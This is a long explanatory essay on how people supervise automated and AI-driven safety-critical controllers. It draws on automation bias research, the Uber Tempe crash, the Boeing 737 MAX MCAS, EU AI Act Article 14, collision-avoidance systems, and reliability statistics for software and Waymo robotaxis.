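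The group whose machine had constant reliability caught 33% of the faults it missed, and the group whose machine had changing reliability caught 82%. Volunteers who only had to watch the gauges caught nearly all of the faults. So the poor performance seems to come from how people divide their attention between tasks rather than from an inability to see the faults. Supervisors do worst when they have other duties and the machine behaves the same way every day, which is also the most common situation.

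Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when better evidence is available. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick studied it in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), using students in a simulated cockpit. Some had an automatic aid that announced events and recommended responses, and the others had only the gauges, which were always right. For the six events that the aid failed to announce, students with the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid made a recommendation that the gauges contradicted, students followed it 65% of the time.

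Professional pilots are also susceptible to automation bias. In a 1998 simulator study by Mosier and colleagues, pilots who received a false engine fire message shut the engine down, although the other engine instruments looked normal. The US Food and Drug Administration now treats automation bias and loss of skill as hazards of devices that control treatment automatically.

Even a supervisor who gets a clear warning needs time to respond. At 30 m/s (108 km/h), a car covers 210 metres during a takeover of seven seconds. Here are some measured times, with the distance at that speed:

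| What researchers measured | Time | Distance at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| First response to a takeover request, average of 129 studies | 2.7 s | 81 m |
| Resuming control after watching the road, median | 4.6 s | 137 m |
| Resuming control after reading, median | 6.1 s | 182 m |
| Resuming control, slowest driver | 25.7 s | 771 m |
| Steering steadily again | 35 to 40 s | 1,050 to 1,200 m |

The first row is from a 2019 meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues. The next three are from Eriksson and Stanton's *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), in which 26 people drove a simulator at 70 mph and took control when prompted. They faced no emergency and could take their time, so the slowest times are longer than people would take in a crisis. The last row, from Merat and colleagues (2014), matters more than the first if the situation requires careful steering.

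Hurrying drivers is also risky. Gold and colleagues (2013) gave drivers who were busy with a tablet either five or seven seconds to deal with an obstacle. With five seconds, drivers acted sooner but generally made worse decisions. A short average takeover time may just mean that the system gives people no time to look around first.

### The crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and an employee sat behind the wheel to supervise. The US National Transportation Safety Board published its findings in 2019.

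The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 110 metres away and travelling at roughly 20 m/s. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle. Each time the label changed, the software discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path.

The software calculated that a collision was imminent when the car was 1.2 seconds from impact. Uber had programmed a one-second pause at this point to keep the car from braking for false alarms. The software did not warn the supervisor during the pause, so the alarm sounded only 0.2 seconds before impact.

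The supervisor had been streaming a television show on a phone and looked up about a second before the crash. The investigators named this distraction as the probable cause and concluded that an attentive supervisor would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react, in a car that brakes at 7 m/s², needs about 59 metres to stop from 20 m/s.

They also blamed Uber. The company had cut the crew from two people to one and had no adequate way to counter complacency. It had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking whenever its own software was driving. In Volvo's later simulations, that braking system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 versions of the encounter. Without this automatic response, which worked in about a second, Uber relied on one person to stay alert through hours of uneventful driving. The supervisor later pleaded guilty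 to endangerment, but prosecutors did not criminally charge the company.

### Control and oversight

Uber recorded its supervisors on camera but rarely reviewed the recordings. A review might have led it to retrain or replace someone, but could not have stopped the car that night. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) uses this difference in timing to distinguish control from oversight. Control happens before or during an action and aims to prevent a failure. Oversight mostly means reviewing past events or setting policy, so that someone can repair the harm or prevent the next failure.

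Each works only under certain conditions:

| Method | Conditions | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Limits built into the system | A well-understood plant, enough feedback, and limits defined for every relevant situation | Gaps in the specification, a broken limiter, deliberate bypass |
| A person who approves or takes over | Attention, training, a clear display, and enough time to understand and act | Boredom, too many alerts, lost skill, slow detection |
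| Review that corrects errors | Reliable records, and harm that somebody can reverse | Late detection, permanent harm |
| Review that prevents repeats | Honest reporting, independence, and a duty to act on findings | Hidden failures, wrong diagnosis, no enforcement |

A bank can use the third method, reviewing records, for much of its fraud because it can often reverse a payment. When the harm is irreversible, as with a fatal overdose in a hospital, reviewing records may save future patients, but something else has to protect the current one.

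The line between the two terms is less clear than their definitions suggest. Manheim and Homewood count watching in real time as "active oversight", but concede that it prevents harm only when it leads to control. They also show that a factory's quality inspector could count either as part of the production system or as a separate check on it. The conditions are more useful than the labels because a company can't meet the conditions by renaming the job.

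They suggest a simple measure for cases where nothing better exists: coverage × detection × remediation. Suppose a supervisor watches a machine 90% of the time, notices a third of the failures that occur while watching, as the volunteers with constant reliability did, and acts in time on half of those. The supervisor then prevents about 15% of all failures. A better display might improve detection, but if the machine fails faster than anyone can react, remediation is zero and the supervisor prevents no failures.

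Conditions can also change after approval. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a self-driving car whose safety depends on a passenger who can drive if heavy rain blinds the sensors. If parents start sending their children to school in it, no passenger can take over, even though the software is unchanged.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law will require providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use, according to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. The overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice faults, interpret its output and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to ignore or reverse its decisions, and to stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it "to a halt in a safe state".

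The law covers two groups of high-risk systems. The first is AI for listed uses, such as safety components in the supply of water, gas and electricity. The second is AI in products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices. The first group was due to comply by August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved that deadline to 2 December 2027 and set a deadline of 2 August 2028 for the second. Older systems are exempt until their design changes significantly, and a manufacturer can keep selling new units of an existing model. Older systems that public authorities use must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed significantly.

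Article 14 doesn't directly apply to cars, aircraft or, since the 2026 change, machinery. It therefore wouldn't directly cover the Tempe car or the airliners discussed below, though it could cover an insulin pump with an AI controller. Lawmakers must take its requirements into account when they write aviation rules, and Europe's aviation regulator has its own oversight requirements. The European Union has told the Commission to write equivalent rules for machinery by August 2028.

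The evidence only partly supports the article's requirements. In a 2000 study by Skitka and colleagues, training people about automation bias reduced how often they followed wrong advice, but not how often they missed events that the automation failed to announce. Pairs made as many errors as individuals, which casts doubt on the article's requirement that two people confirm certain biometric identifications. However, the law requires the two people to check separately, while the pairs in the study worked together.

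Laux and Ruschemeier point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the law requires providers to enable awareness of automation bias and divides the duty to reduce it unevenly between providers and the organisations that use their systems. A provider might meet its duty by including a good chapter on the bias in a manual, but that might do little to help a nurse who is caring for twelve patients.

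The stop button in Article 14 is useful only if the system has a safe stopped state, which an aircraft in flight does not. The article sets no minimum time for a person to respond, although a strict regulator could read one into the word "effectively", since nobody can effectively oversee a system that causes harm before they can react. Providers can also meet the article's requirements with measures built into the system, which could include verified limits and backup controllers.

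Regulators could judge human supervision better from records of real use than from a job description. The law firm DLA Piper advises companies to record and analyse overrides. A year without overrides could mean that the system was always right or that nobody was checking. Planting false outputs would show which, but Bainbridge warns that artificially raising the failure rate would make operators distrust the machine. Companies could plant false outputs in simulator sessions instead.

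### The Boeing 737 MAX

If people can't react in time, the obvious alternative is to let the machine overrule them. Boeing's 737 MAX is the usual example of the danger of doing this carelessly. Its engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and sat further forward, so at steep angles to the airflow they tended to push the nose up, which made the control column feel lighter than the rules allow. Boeing added a program called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the adjustable surface at the tail.

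The first version operated only in fast, tight turns. It required both a steep angle and high acceleration, and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees per activation. In 2016, flight tests revealed a similar handling problem at low speed, where the tail has to move further to produce the same effect. Boeing more than quadrupled the limit, to 2.5 degrees, and dropped the acceleration requirement, because an aircraft can approach a stall at low speed without unusual acceleration. The accident report by Indonesia's transport safety committee (2019) and the US House transportation committee's report (2020) describe the increase. The US transportation department's inspector general found that key certification engineers at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) didn't know about it.

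The remaining trigger relied on only one sensor per flight, although the aircraft had two vanes that measured its angle to the airflow. The 2.5-degree limit applied to each activation, not to the total movement. After a pilot corrected the stabiliser with the electric switches on the control column, MCAS waited five seconds and acted again if the reading was still high. If a pilot restores 2 of the 2.5 degrees each time, the stabiliser is 2.5 degrees further towards a dive after five activations than it was at the start. The insulin pump's cap on corrections has the same weakness, but the pump has other checks.

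On 29 October 2018, the active angle-of-attack vane on Lion Air Flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the captain countered it more than 20 times before handing over to the first officer, who corrected it less strongly. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The day before, a different crew had met the same fault on the same aircraft and survived by switching off the electric motor that moves the stabiliser, as suggested by a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit.

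Boeing relied on pilots to protect against this fault, though it had left MCAS out of the flight manual. It assumed they would recognise the problem and respond within about four seconds. MCAS moved the stabiliser 0.27 degrees per second, or about 1.1 degrees in that time. In one of Boeing's simulator tests in 2012, a pilot took more than ten seconds and judged the outcome catastrophic. In ten seconds, the later version of MCAS could move the stabiliser the full 2.5 degrees. The pilots also had to deal with a false stall warning and conflicting speed readings. Pulling back on the column stopped unwanted automatic trim on earlier 737s, but it didn't stop MCAS.

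A way to cancel an override has to work in the conditions that the override creates. After the first crash, Boeing told crews to use the cutoff switches. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 did so on 10 March 2019, but by then the aircraft was flying so fast that the force of the air on the tail kept them from turning the manual trim wheel. They restored electric power, MCAS acted again, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

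The FAA let the aircraft fly again in November 2020 after Boeing changed MCAS. The program now compares the readings from both vanes and switches off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It acts only once for each event, and it can't move the stabiliser further than the pilot can counter by pulling on the column.

### When machine priority saves lives

Fighter pilots sometimes fly undamaged aircraft into the ground because they lose consciousness in a hard turn, lose their sense of which way is up, or fixate on a target. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology* attributes about half of F-16 losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to ground collisions. DefenceTalk counts 34 such accidents with 24 deaths between 1992 and 2004.

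The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) uses satellite positioning and a digital map of the terrain to predict the aircraft's path. If a collision is about to become unavoidable, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. A fighter flying at 250 m/s in a 30-degree dive loses 125 metres of height every second. A pull-up at five times the force of gravity follows a curve with a radius of about 1,560 metres, and the aircraft loses about 210 metres before it levels out. The system can wait until the aircraft has little more than that height left. A pilot who needs two seconds to react would need another 250 metres, and one who has blacked out for 15 seconds would fall nearly 1,900 metres.

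The designers required the system first to do no harm, then not to impede the pilot, and only then to prevent collisions. That order explains why it waits until the last moment to act. A pilot flying low on purpose will almost always pull up first, so the system rarely interferes. According to Asia Times, the system returns control once the aircraft is at a safe altitude, and according to Defence Blog, the pilot can override it. Air Combat Command reports that by autumn 2010, test aircraft had made 1,670 automatic pull-ups on 103 flights without a failure.

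Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014, the highest available count. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Any such count involves judging what a pilot would have done otherwise. The F-22 has a different version, and Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* describes three incidents that the Air Force Safety Center counts as saves, while Lockheed Martin counts only one. But even the lower F-16 figure is large compared with the two deaths a year that occurred before the system existed. The system is also coming to two types of US Navy jet, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS*.

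Airliners use a different system to avoid hitting each other. It exchanges signals with nearby aircraft about once a second, and when two are on a collision course, their systems coordinate to tell one crew to climb and the other to descend. On most aircraft it can't move the controls, so its effect depends on whether pilots follow its instructions.

On 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a DHL cargo jet converged at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, in southern Germany. The air traffic controller, who was working alone, noticed the danger late and told the Russian crew to descend. Seven seconds later, the jets' collision-avoidance systems directed the Russian crew to climb and the cargo crew to descend. The controller, unaware of this advice, repeated the instruction to descend. The Russian crew followed the controller and the cargo crew followed their collision-avoidance system, so both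 aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

If both crews had obeyed their collision-avoidance systems, the aircraft would have missed each other. They would probably also have missed if both crews had ignored the systems, since the cargo jet would have stayed level while the other descended. The danger arose because one crew obeyed and the other did not. The German investigators' report (2004) found that the rules on whether to follow the system or the controller were incomplete and partly contradictory. International rules now tell pilots to follow the system even if a controller says otherwise. The system should take priority here because it has fresher data than the controller and because the other crew is already acting on the same plan.

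Garmin's Autoland has much more authority. It can choose an airport, fly there, talk to controllers by radio, land and stop the aircraft. A passenger can start it with a button, and it can start itself if the pilot seems incapacitated. *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (Sweeney and Ali, 2025) reports its first use in an emergency, on 20 December 2025. A Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers suddenly lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, Colorado, and the system landed it near Denver.

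The operator said that the pilots remained conscious and capable throughout, although early reports had suggested they were incapacitated (Aviation A2Z, *Garmin Autoland Lands Plane but Pilots Were Not Incapacitated*, 2025). They put on oxygen masks and chose to leave the system engaged (heise online, *Garmin Autoland lands King Air autonomously in emergency for the first time*). The landing is therefore good evidence that Autoland works in a real emergency, but not that it saved anyone, because the pilots could probably have landed the aircraft themselves. It also wasn't strictly an override, because the pilots could have taken over.

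### Choosing when the machine should win

Let *p* be the chance that the danger is real when an override triggers. Let *H* be the harm that the machine prevents and a person would not, and *F* the harm it causes when the trigger is false. The override is worth having if

*p* · *H* > (1 − *p*) · *F*

Suppose a real danger occurs on one flight in 100,000, and a sensor falsely reports one on one flight in 10,000. Only about 9% of the triggers are then real, so *H* would have to be ten times as large as *F* to justify overruling the pilot. If two independent sensors must agree, both give a false report on only one flight in 100 million, and 99.9% of the triggers are real. But one broken sensor then disables the protection, which matters little if pilots can fly safely without it.

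A narrow trigger also raises *p*. Lack of time raises *H*, because a person could not have done the job instead. Short interventions and a working way to cancel reduce *F*. The systems compare like this:

| System | Time a person would have | Trigger | Size and length of the intervention | How to cancel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCAS before 2019 | Usually enough, with a separate stall warning | One vane | 2.5 degrees, repeated without limit | Cut power to the trim motor, then turn a wheel by hand |
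| MCAS since 2020 | The same | Two vanes that agree | Once per event, within what the column can counter | Pull on the column, or cut power |
| Collision avoidance | About 15 to 35 seconds | Signals exchanged by both aircraft | Advice until the aircraft are clear | The pilot can disobey, but the rules forbid it in most cases |
| Auto GCAS | Almost none | Predicted impact that is about to become unavoidable | A pull-up lasting seconds | Pilot override |
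| Autoland | None if the pilot is incapacitated | A button, or signs of incapacitation | The rest of the flight | The pilot can switch it off |

The original MCAS did badly in every column of the table. Its *H* was also small, because it was meant to correct how the control column felt in situations that airline pilots rarely enter. Yet a false trigger could destroy the aircraft. Autoland shows that an override doesn't have to be brief if nobody on board can fly the aircraft.

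Redundant sensors help only if they fail independently. In November 2014, two of the three angle-of-attack vanes on a Lufthansa Airbus A321 froze in the same position after take-off from Bilbao. The computers rejected the third vane, which was correct, and pushed the nose down. The aircraft lost about 4,000 feet, and the crew recovered only because they had height to spare and found a way to disable the automatic protection.

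Making it easy to cancel the machine's action is also risky, because the person most likely to cancel may be the one who is wrong. A disoriented pilot can feel certain that a correct recovery is a malfunction, and the Russian crew at Überlingen in effect cancelled good advice. Cancelling makes the most sense when the person has information that the machine lacks, as when a pilot can see that the aircraft is level while a broken vane indicates a steep climb. When the machine has the better information and only a second or two remains, it is safer to let it finish a short manoeuvre and then return control.

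## How much evidence is needed before a controller is given more authority?

Whether a life-critical controller should act without a person, or overrule one, depends partly on how often it fails. Testers can count common failures, but the worst failures should be so rare that testers never see one. A test record with no failures is also weaker evidence of safety than most people expect.

### What a clean record proves

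Suppose a controller fails at random, at a constant rate of *λ* failures an hour. The chance that it runs for *n* hours without failing is e^(−*λn*), which drops to 5% when *λn* reaches about 3. So after *n* hours without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that

*λ* < 3/*n*

Aircraft designers commonly work to a limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Demonstrating that by testing would take 3 billion hours without a catastrophic failure, which is about 340,000 years on one machine or 340 years on a thousand.

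The target is less extreme than it sounds. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out that at this rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft still has about a one in ten chance of such a failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

One shortcut engineers have tried is to fix each bug that testing reveals, plot how the failure rate falls, and extrapolate. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, did this for six programs. The trends implied that engineers would have to remove between 9 and 58 bugs to reach the target, and that the last bug alone would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to appear. Testing reveals the bugs that cause frequent failures first, so later bugs take longer to find and fixing them lowers the failure rate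 less. In a command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, total testing time grew almost twelvefold while the average time between failures grew less than fourfold.

Testing faster than real time helps only with slow controllers. A flight controller reads its inputs ten or more times a second, which leaves little room to speed up. An insulin pump decides every five minutes. If a computer could simulate each decision in a tenth of a second, it would have to run for about 380 years, by Butler and Finelli's formula, before a pump that met their target would be expected to fail once. A thousand computers could do that testing in under five months. But the test would cover only simulated patients, and the decisions wouldn't be independent trials, because each dose depends on earlier ones.

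Companies can also have several teams write the same program and let the versions vote. In experiments, this helped much less than it would have if the versions had failed independently, because inputs that are hard for one team tend to be hard for the others.

Littlewood and Strigini also ask what a clean record should lead someone to believe. In the simplest version of their formula, the chance of getting through the next *t* hours is

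(*b* + *n*) / (*b* + *n* + *t*)

where *b* expresses earlier confidence as a number of imaginary clean hours. Someone who starts with no idea has a *b* of zero, and after *n* clean hours should expect an even chance of a failure in the next *n*. Someone who already gave the controller an even chance of lasting a million hours has a *b* of a million, and a 1,000-hour test raises that figure to 1,001,000. Almost all of the final confidence was there before the test, so it needs evidence of its own.

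Testing can show that a system meets a modest reliability target. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Showing that a shutdown system fails at most once in 1,000 demands takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, or less than 11 days at one trial every five minutes. Engineers can test a simple backup this way, which is another reason to rely on it instead of the main controller.

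### Test-driving cars

The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated that autonomous cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher than this. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

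That assumes no deaths. If the cars were really 20% safer than human drivers, they would have to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of proving it, which would take the same fleet roughly 500 years. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so 3.9 million injury-free miles would be enough to show that the cars at least match the human rate of reported injuries.

The figure of 11 billion miles has become a standard argument that nobody can prove autonomous cars safe by driving them, but it depends heavily on the assumption that the cars have 20% fewer deaths. Larger improvements are easier to detect, so if the cars had 80% fewer deaths, about 580 million miles would probably be enough. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion among safety engineers, objects that developers always take many precautions first, so it is better to ask how much the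 driving adds to the confidence those precautions justify. The contributor still finds strong claims hard to prove.

### The robotaxi record

Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs driverless taxis in several American cities, and by the end of June 2026 they had covered 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat. Waymo compares their crashes with those that human drivers would have had over the same distance. It counts every crash in which another vehicle or person made contact with a moving or stopped Waymo in traffic, whoever was at fault. For crashes that injured anyone, the main types were:

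| Crash type | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Sideways contact between vehicles | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Collision following an earlier crash | 55 | 23 | −59% |
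| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Overall, Waymo had 82% fewer injury crashes and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death.

The human figures come from police records of passenger vehicles in the same cities. Waymo leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury figures because about 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without this correction, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%, which is still large.

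Researchers outside Waymo reached a similar conclusion by another method. For *Rise of the machines* (2026), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, read the reports of 736 crashes involving several companies' automated cars and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. Insurance claims can be compared without judging which crashes would be reported to the police. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a comparison over 25.3 million miles in which Waymo had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injury.

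Most of the remaining rear-end crashes seem to start with the other driver. In Teoh and colleagues' data on two-vehicle rear-end crashes, the Waymo hit the car in front in two and was hit from behind in 13. A car that brakes needlessly can also get hit from behind, but Waymo's rate of being hit was no higher than that of human drivers and may have been lower. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 later crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag, and found serious mistakes by other drivers in many of them.

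The results for single cities are much less stable. Waymo reports a 90% reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco, the largest among its three biggest markets. But IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports only a 35% reduction in police-reportable crashes there, compared with 76% in Phoenix. The two comparisons cover different years and kinds of crash, and the human drivers in IIHS's comparison came from a wider area that includes Oakland. In Atlanta, Waymo reports no serious crashes, a 100% reduction, but human drivers would have had only about two on average over the same distance, and would have had none about 15% of the time.

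Some of the reduction in injuries also has nothing to do with driving skill. In 31 of the 64 crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, the Waymo was empty, so fewer people were there to get hurt. The results apply only to Waymo, because the other companies don't publish their driverless mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) works around the missing mileage by comparing the mix of crash types instead of their rate, which can show what kinds of crash a system tends to have but not how often it has them.

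### Deaths

The human drivers in Teoh and colleagues' study had 4,895 involvements in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, we would expect 1.1 involvements over Waymo's 50 million miles. Waymo had none, but human drivers covering the same distance would also have had none about a third of the time.

The 271 million miles to June 2026 are more informative, but the conclusion depends on which human rate is used for comparison. At the rate from Teoh and colleagues' study, human drivers would have been involved in about six fatal crashes over that distance. At Kalra and Paddock's national rate, which counts deaths and includes freeways, the expected number is about three. Suppose a robotaxi fleet had two fatal crashes. Human drivers would have two or fewer 42% of the time if the expected number were three, and 6% of the time if it were six.

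Waymo's public comparison with human drivers groups fatal crashes with those that cause serious injuries. The fleet had about three such crashes where human drivers would have had about 58, which is strong evidence that it has fewer of them overall. Deaths are probably lower too, since many of the same kinds of collisions cause both. But the figures can't rule out a rare fault that kills people without noticeably changing the number of serious injuries.

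Researchers also have to decide which deaths to count. In Dallas in August 2026, a car struck a man, who then hit a Waymo in the opposite lane and died (CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026)). A count that ignores fault would include his death, but a count of deaths the robotaxi caused might not. One such case matters when the expected total is only three to six deaths.

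Better evidence should be available soon. Waymo (2026) reported just over 220 million miles to the end of March, and the fleet is adding about 50 million a quarter. At that pace it would reach 580 million around the start of 2028. Those miles won't all count in full, because the cars and their surroundings will change over that time.

### Evidence besides testing

Regulators have approved systems that no test could show to be safe. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority certified the Airbus A320, an early airliner that depended on digital flight controls. *Design for Validation* quotes the authority's head of avionics, Brian Perry, admitting that it could not fully verify the aircraft's software. In such cases, regulators rely on several kinds of evidence.

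Formal verification proves mathematically that a program has a property, such as never commanding more than 3.2 units of insulin in 45 minutes, for every possible input. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini objected that proofs could contain mistakes and that a proof covers a description of the system, not the system itself. Computer checking has largely dealt with the first objection but not the second. For example, a proved dose cap does not protect the patient if someone fills the pump with double-strength insulin.

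Simulation can create dangerous situations far more often than they occur on the road. Suppose a pedestrian steps out close in front of a car once every 10 million miles. Engineers simulate 10,000 such events, and the car hits the pedestrian in 20. The estimated rate is

(1/10,000,000) × (20/10,000) = 1 crash per 5 billion miles

Real driving would take 100 billion miles to produce the same 20 crashes. But the estimate is only as accurate as the two numbers used to calculate it. If pedestrians step out five times as often in a new city, the crash rate is five times as high. The estimate also includes only situations that someone thought to simulate. For example, a simulation that gave Uber's software the correct label for Elaine Herzberg from the start would have missed the relabelling fault in the Tempe crash.

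Engineers can check a simulator by using it to predict something common, such as hard braking, and comparing the prediction with road data. A close match makes the simulator more credible, though it may still be wrong about the rare events it was built to study.

Operating history is the most direct evidence, but it comes late and applies only to the conditions in which the system operated. A company's record with earlier products is weaker evidence. If a team has succeeded on all of its last 20 projects, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives the next one a 21 in 22 chance of success. That leaves a 4.5% chance of failure, which is far too high for a flight controller.

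Designers can sometimes combine modest evidence into a stronger claim. *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture* covers a system with two channels, one complex and one simple enough that it might contain no faults at all. If either channel can prevent the accident, the chance that both fail when needed is at most

*p*A × *p*B

where *p*A is the chance that the complex channel fails and *p*B the chance that the simple one contains any fault. With *p*A at 1 in 10,000, which 30,000 clean trials could support, and *p*B at 1 in 1,000, the result is 1 in 10 million. The hard part is justifying *p*B. A record of 20 perfect projects supports only about 1 in 22, so the case for 1 in 1,000 would have to come from proof and from the simplicity of the design. The formula also covers design faults only, and a broken sensor could still disable both channels.

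### Safety cases

A safety case organises this evidence into an argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For an insulin pump, the main claim might be that the controller gives an adult a dangerous dose less than once in 300 years of use. A proof that the dose cap holds, laboratory tests of the sensor, simulated meals and a clinical trial could each support part of that claim. The case should also list its assumptions, such as standard-strength insulin, so that reviewers can challenge them and the company can monitor whether they still hold. Waymo uses a safety case to decide whether its cars are ready, and afterwards checks that judgement against crash data.

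Safety cases are weakest where they combine separate pieces of evidence into a conclusion. Littlewood and Strigini complained that people usually do this informally and unconvincingly. When they tried to combine a good development record and a long test without failures mathematically, confidence rose, but not dramatically. A reviewer can therefore accept every piece of evidence in a safety case and still have good reason to reject the main figure it claims.

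The FAA issued two research reports in mid-2026 on making such arguments for machine learning. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), which followed a three-year project, reviews ways to verify and test learned systems, along with runtime assurance and plans for handling failures. It calls for new AI-specific standards and finds that assurance and certification methods still need significant advances before such systems can go into safety-critical use.

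*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) attempts a full argument for one example, a neural network that helps to line an aircraft up with the runway. DAL A is the strictest of aviation's five design assurance levels and covers functions whose failure could be catastrophic. Conventional aviation standards require engineers to trace each piece of code to a requirement, which they can't do for the individual numbers in a neural network. The researchers instead used three "overarching properties":

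- Intent: the written requirements describe what the aircraft really needs.
- Correctness: the system meets those requirements in all foreseeable conditions.
- Innocuity: anything the system does beyond the requirements causes no unacceptable harm.

Innocuity is probably the hardest to argue, because nobody can identify which part of a network does something extra. The report suggests writing requirements that directly address unpredictable behaviour. The runway system is a worked example, not an approved product, and the argument covers only networks trained on labelled examples. The researchers concede that the approach needs more work before it is robust and practical.

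### What an update does to the evidence

American telephone switches lost no more than three minutes of service a year until 15 January 1990, when much of AT&T's long-distance network failed for about nine hours. A fault in an update that AT&T had installed a month earlier caused the failure, so the years of excellent service before the update were evidence about a different version of the software.

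An update doesn't erase all earlier evidence, but even a small doubt about it can outweigh a long record. Suppose a car's old software crashes once every 100 million miles. The engineers are 99% sure that the new version is just as safe, and see a 1% chance that it has a fault causing a crash every 100,000 miles. The expected number of crashes per 100 million miles is then

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 1,000 ≈ 11

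The expected crash rate is eleven times the old one, and the 1% chance of a fault accounts for nearly all of it. A fault this large can be found quickly. A car with the fault would have only a 0.7% chance of driving 500,000 miles without a crash. If the new version does so, the chance that it has the fault drops to about 1 in 15,000, and the expected crash rate drops to 1.07 times the old one. A fault that only doubled the crash rate would take hundreds of millions of miles to detect.

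New conditions weaken evidence in much the same way. Waymo's comparison excludes freeways, so it provides little evidence of how the cars would handle a stopped lorry at 65 mph. A system that keeps learning during use creates the same problem continuously, though medical regulators can approve some kinds of change in advance.

### Staged release

Companies can widen a controller's authority in stages to limit the harm from what they don't yet know. The controller starts in shadow operation, where it receives real measurements and records what it would have done, but controls nothing. It then gives advice that a person can accept or refuse. Next it acts alone within tight limits, and finally within wider ones.

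Suppose a manufacturer wants its insulin pump to cover meals without being told about them. It defines a dangerous dose as one that would take glucose below 54 mg/dL if nobody intervened. After *n* meals with no dangerous dose, the upper bound on the rate is 3/*n*. If the next stage covers *m* meals, it should produce at most 3*m*/*n* dangerous doses. The manufacturer decides to risk no more than one at each stage, so *m* can be at most *n*/3:

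| Stage | What the controller may do | People and days | Meals | Upper bound if no dangerous dose occurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow | Record the dose it would give | 1,000 people, 100 days | 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Advice | Suggest a dose for the user to confirm | 300 people, 100 days | 90,000 | 1 in 30,000 |
| Limited authority | Give up to 2 units a meal | 100 people, 100 days | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
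| Wider authority | Give up to 7 units a meal | 100 people, 30 days | 9,000 | 1 in 3,000 |

The number of meals falls as authority grows because each stage relies on evidence from a less demanding one. The dose limit adds further protection. By the earlier rule of thumb, 2 units lower glucose by about 90 mg/dL. If the pump may give them only at readings of 160 or above, and no other insulin is active, an unnecessary dose would take the person no lower than about 70. A dangerous low would also require a false sensor reading.

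After the first month of wider authority, the manufacturer can add more users in rounds. Under the same rule, each round can cover a third as many meals as the record so far, so reaching a million meals takes 17 rounds. If the manufacturer accepted three expected dangerous doses per round, it could double the record each time and reach a million in seven rounds. A million meals without a dangerous dose would put the bound at one dangerous dose per person in about 300 years.

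The calculation assumes that the rate of dangerous doses stays the same from one stage to the next. This assumption is weakest at the start. In shadow operation, the controller's doses never reach the patient, so the test can't show whether it would overcorrect and make glucose swing. During the advice stage, users may refuse the worst suggestions or accept everything without checking. The manufacturer should therefore count every dangerous suggestion, including those that nobody followed.

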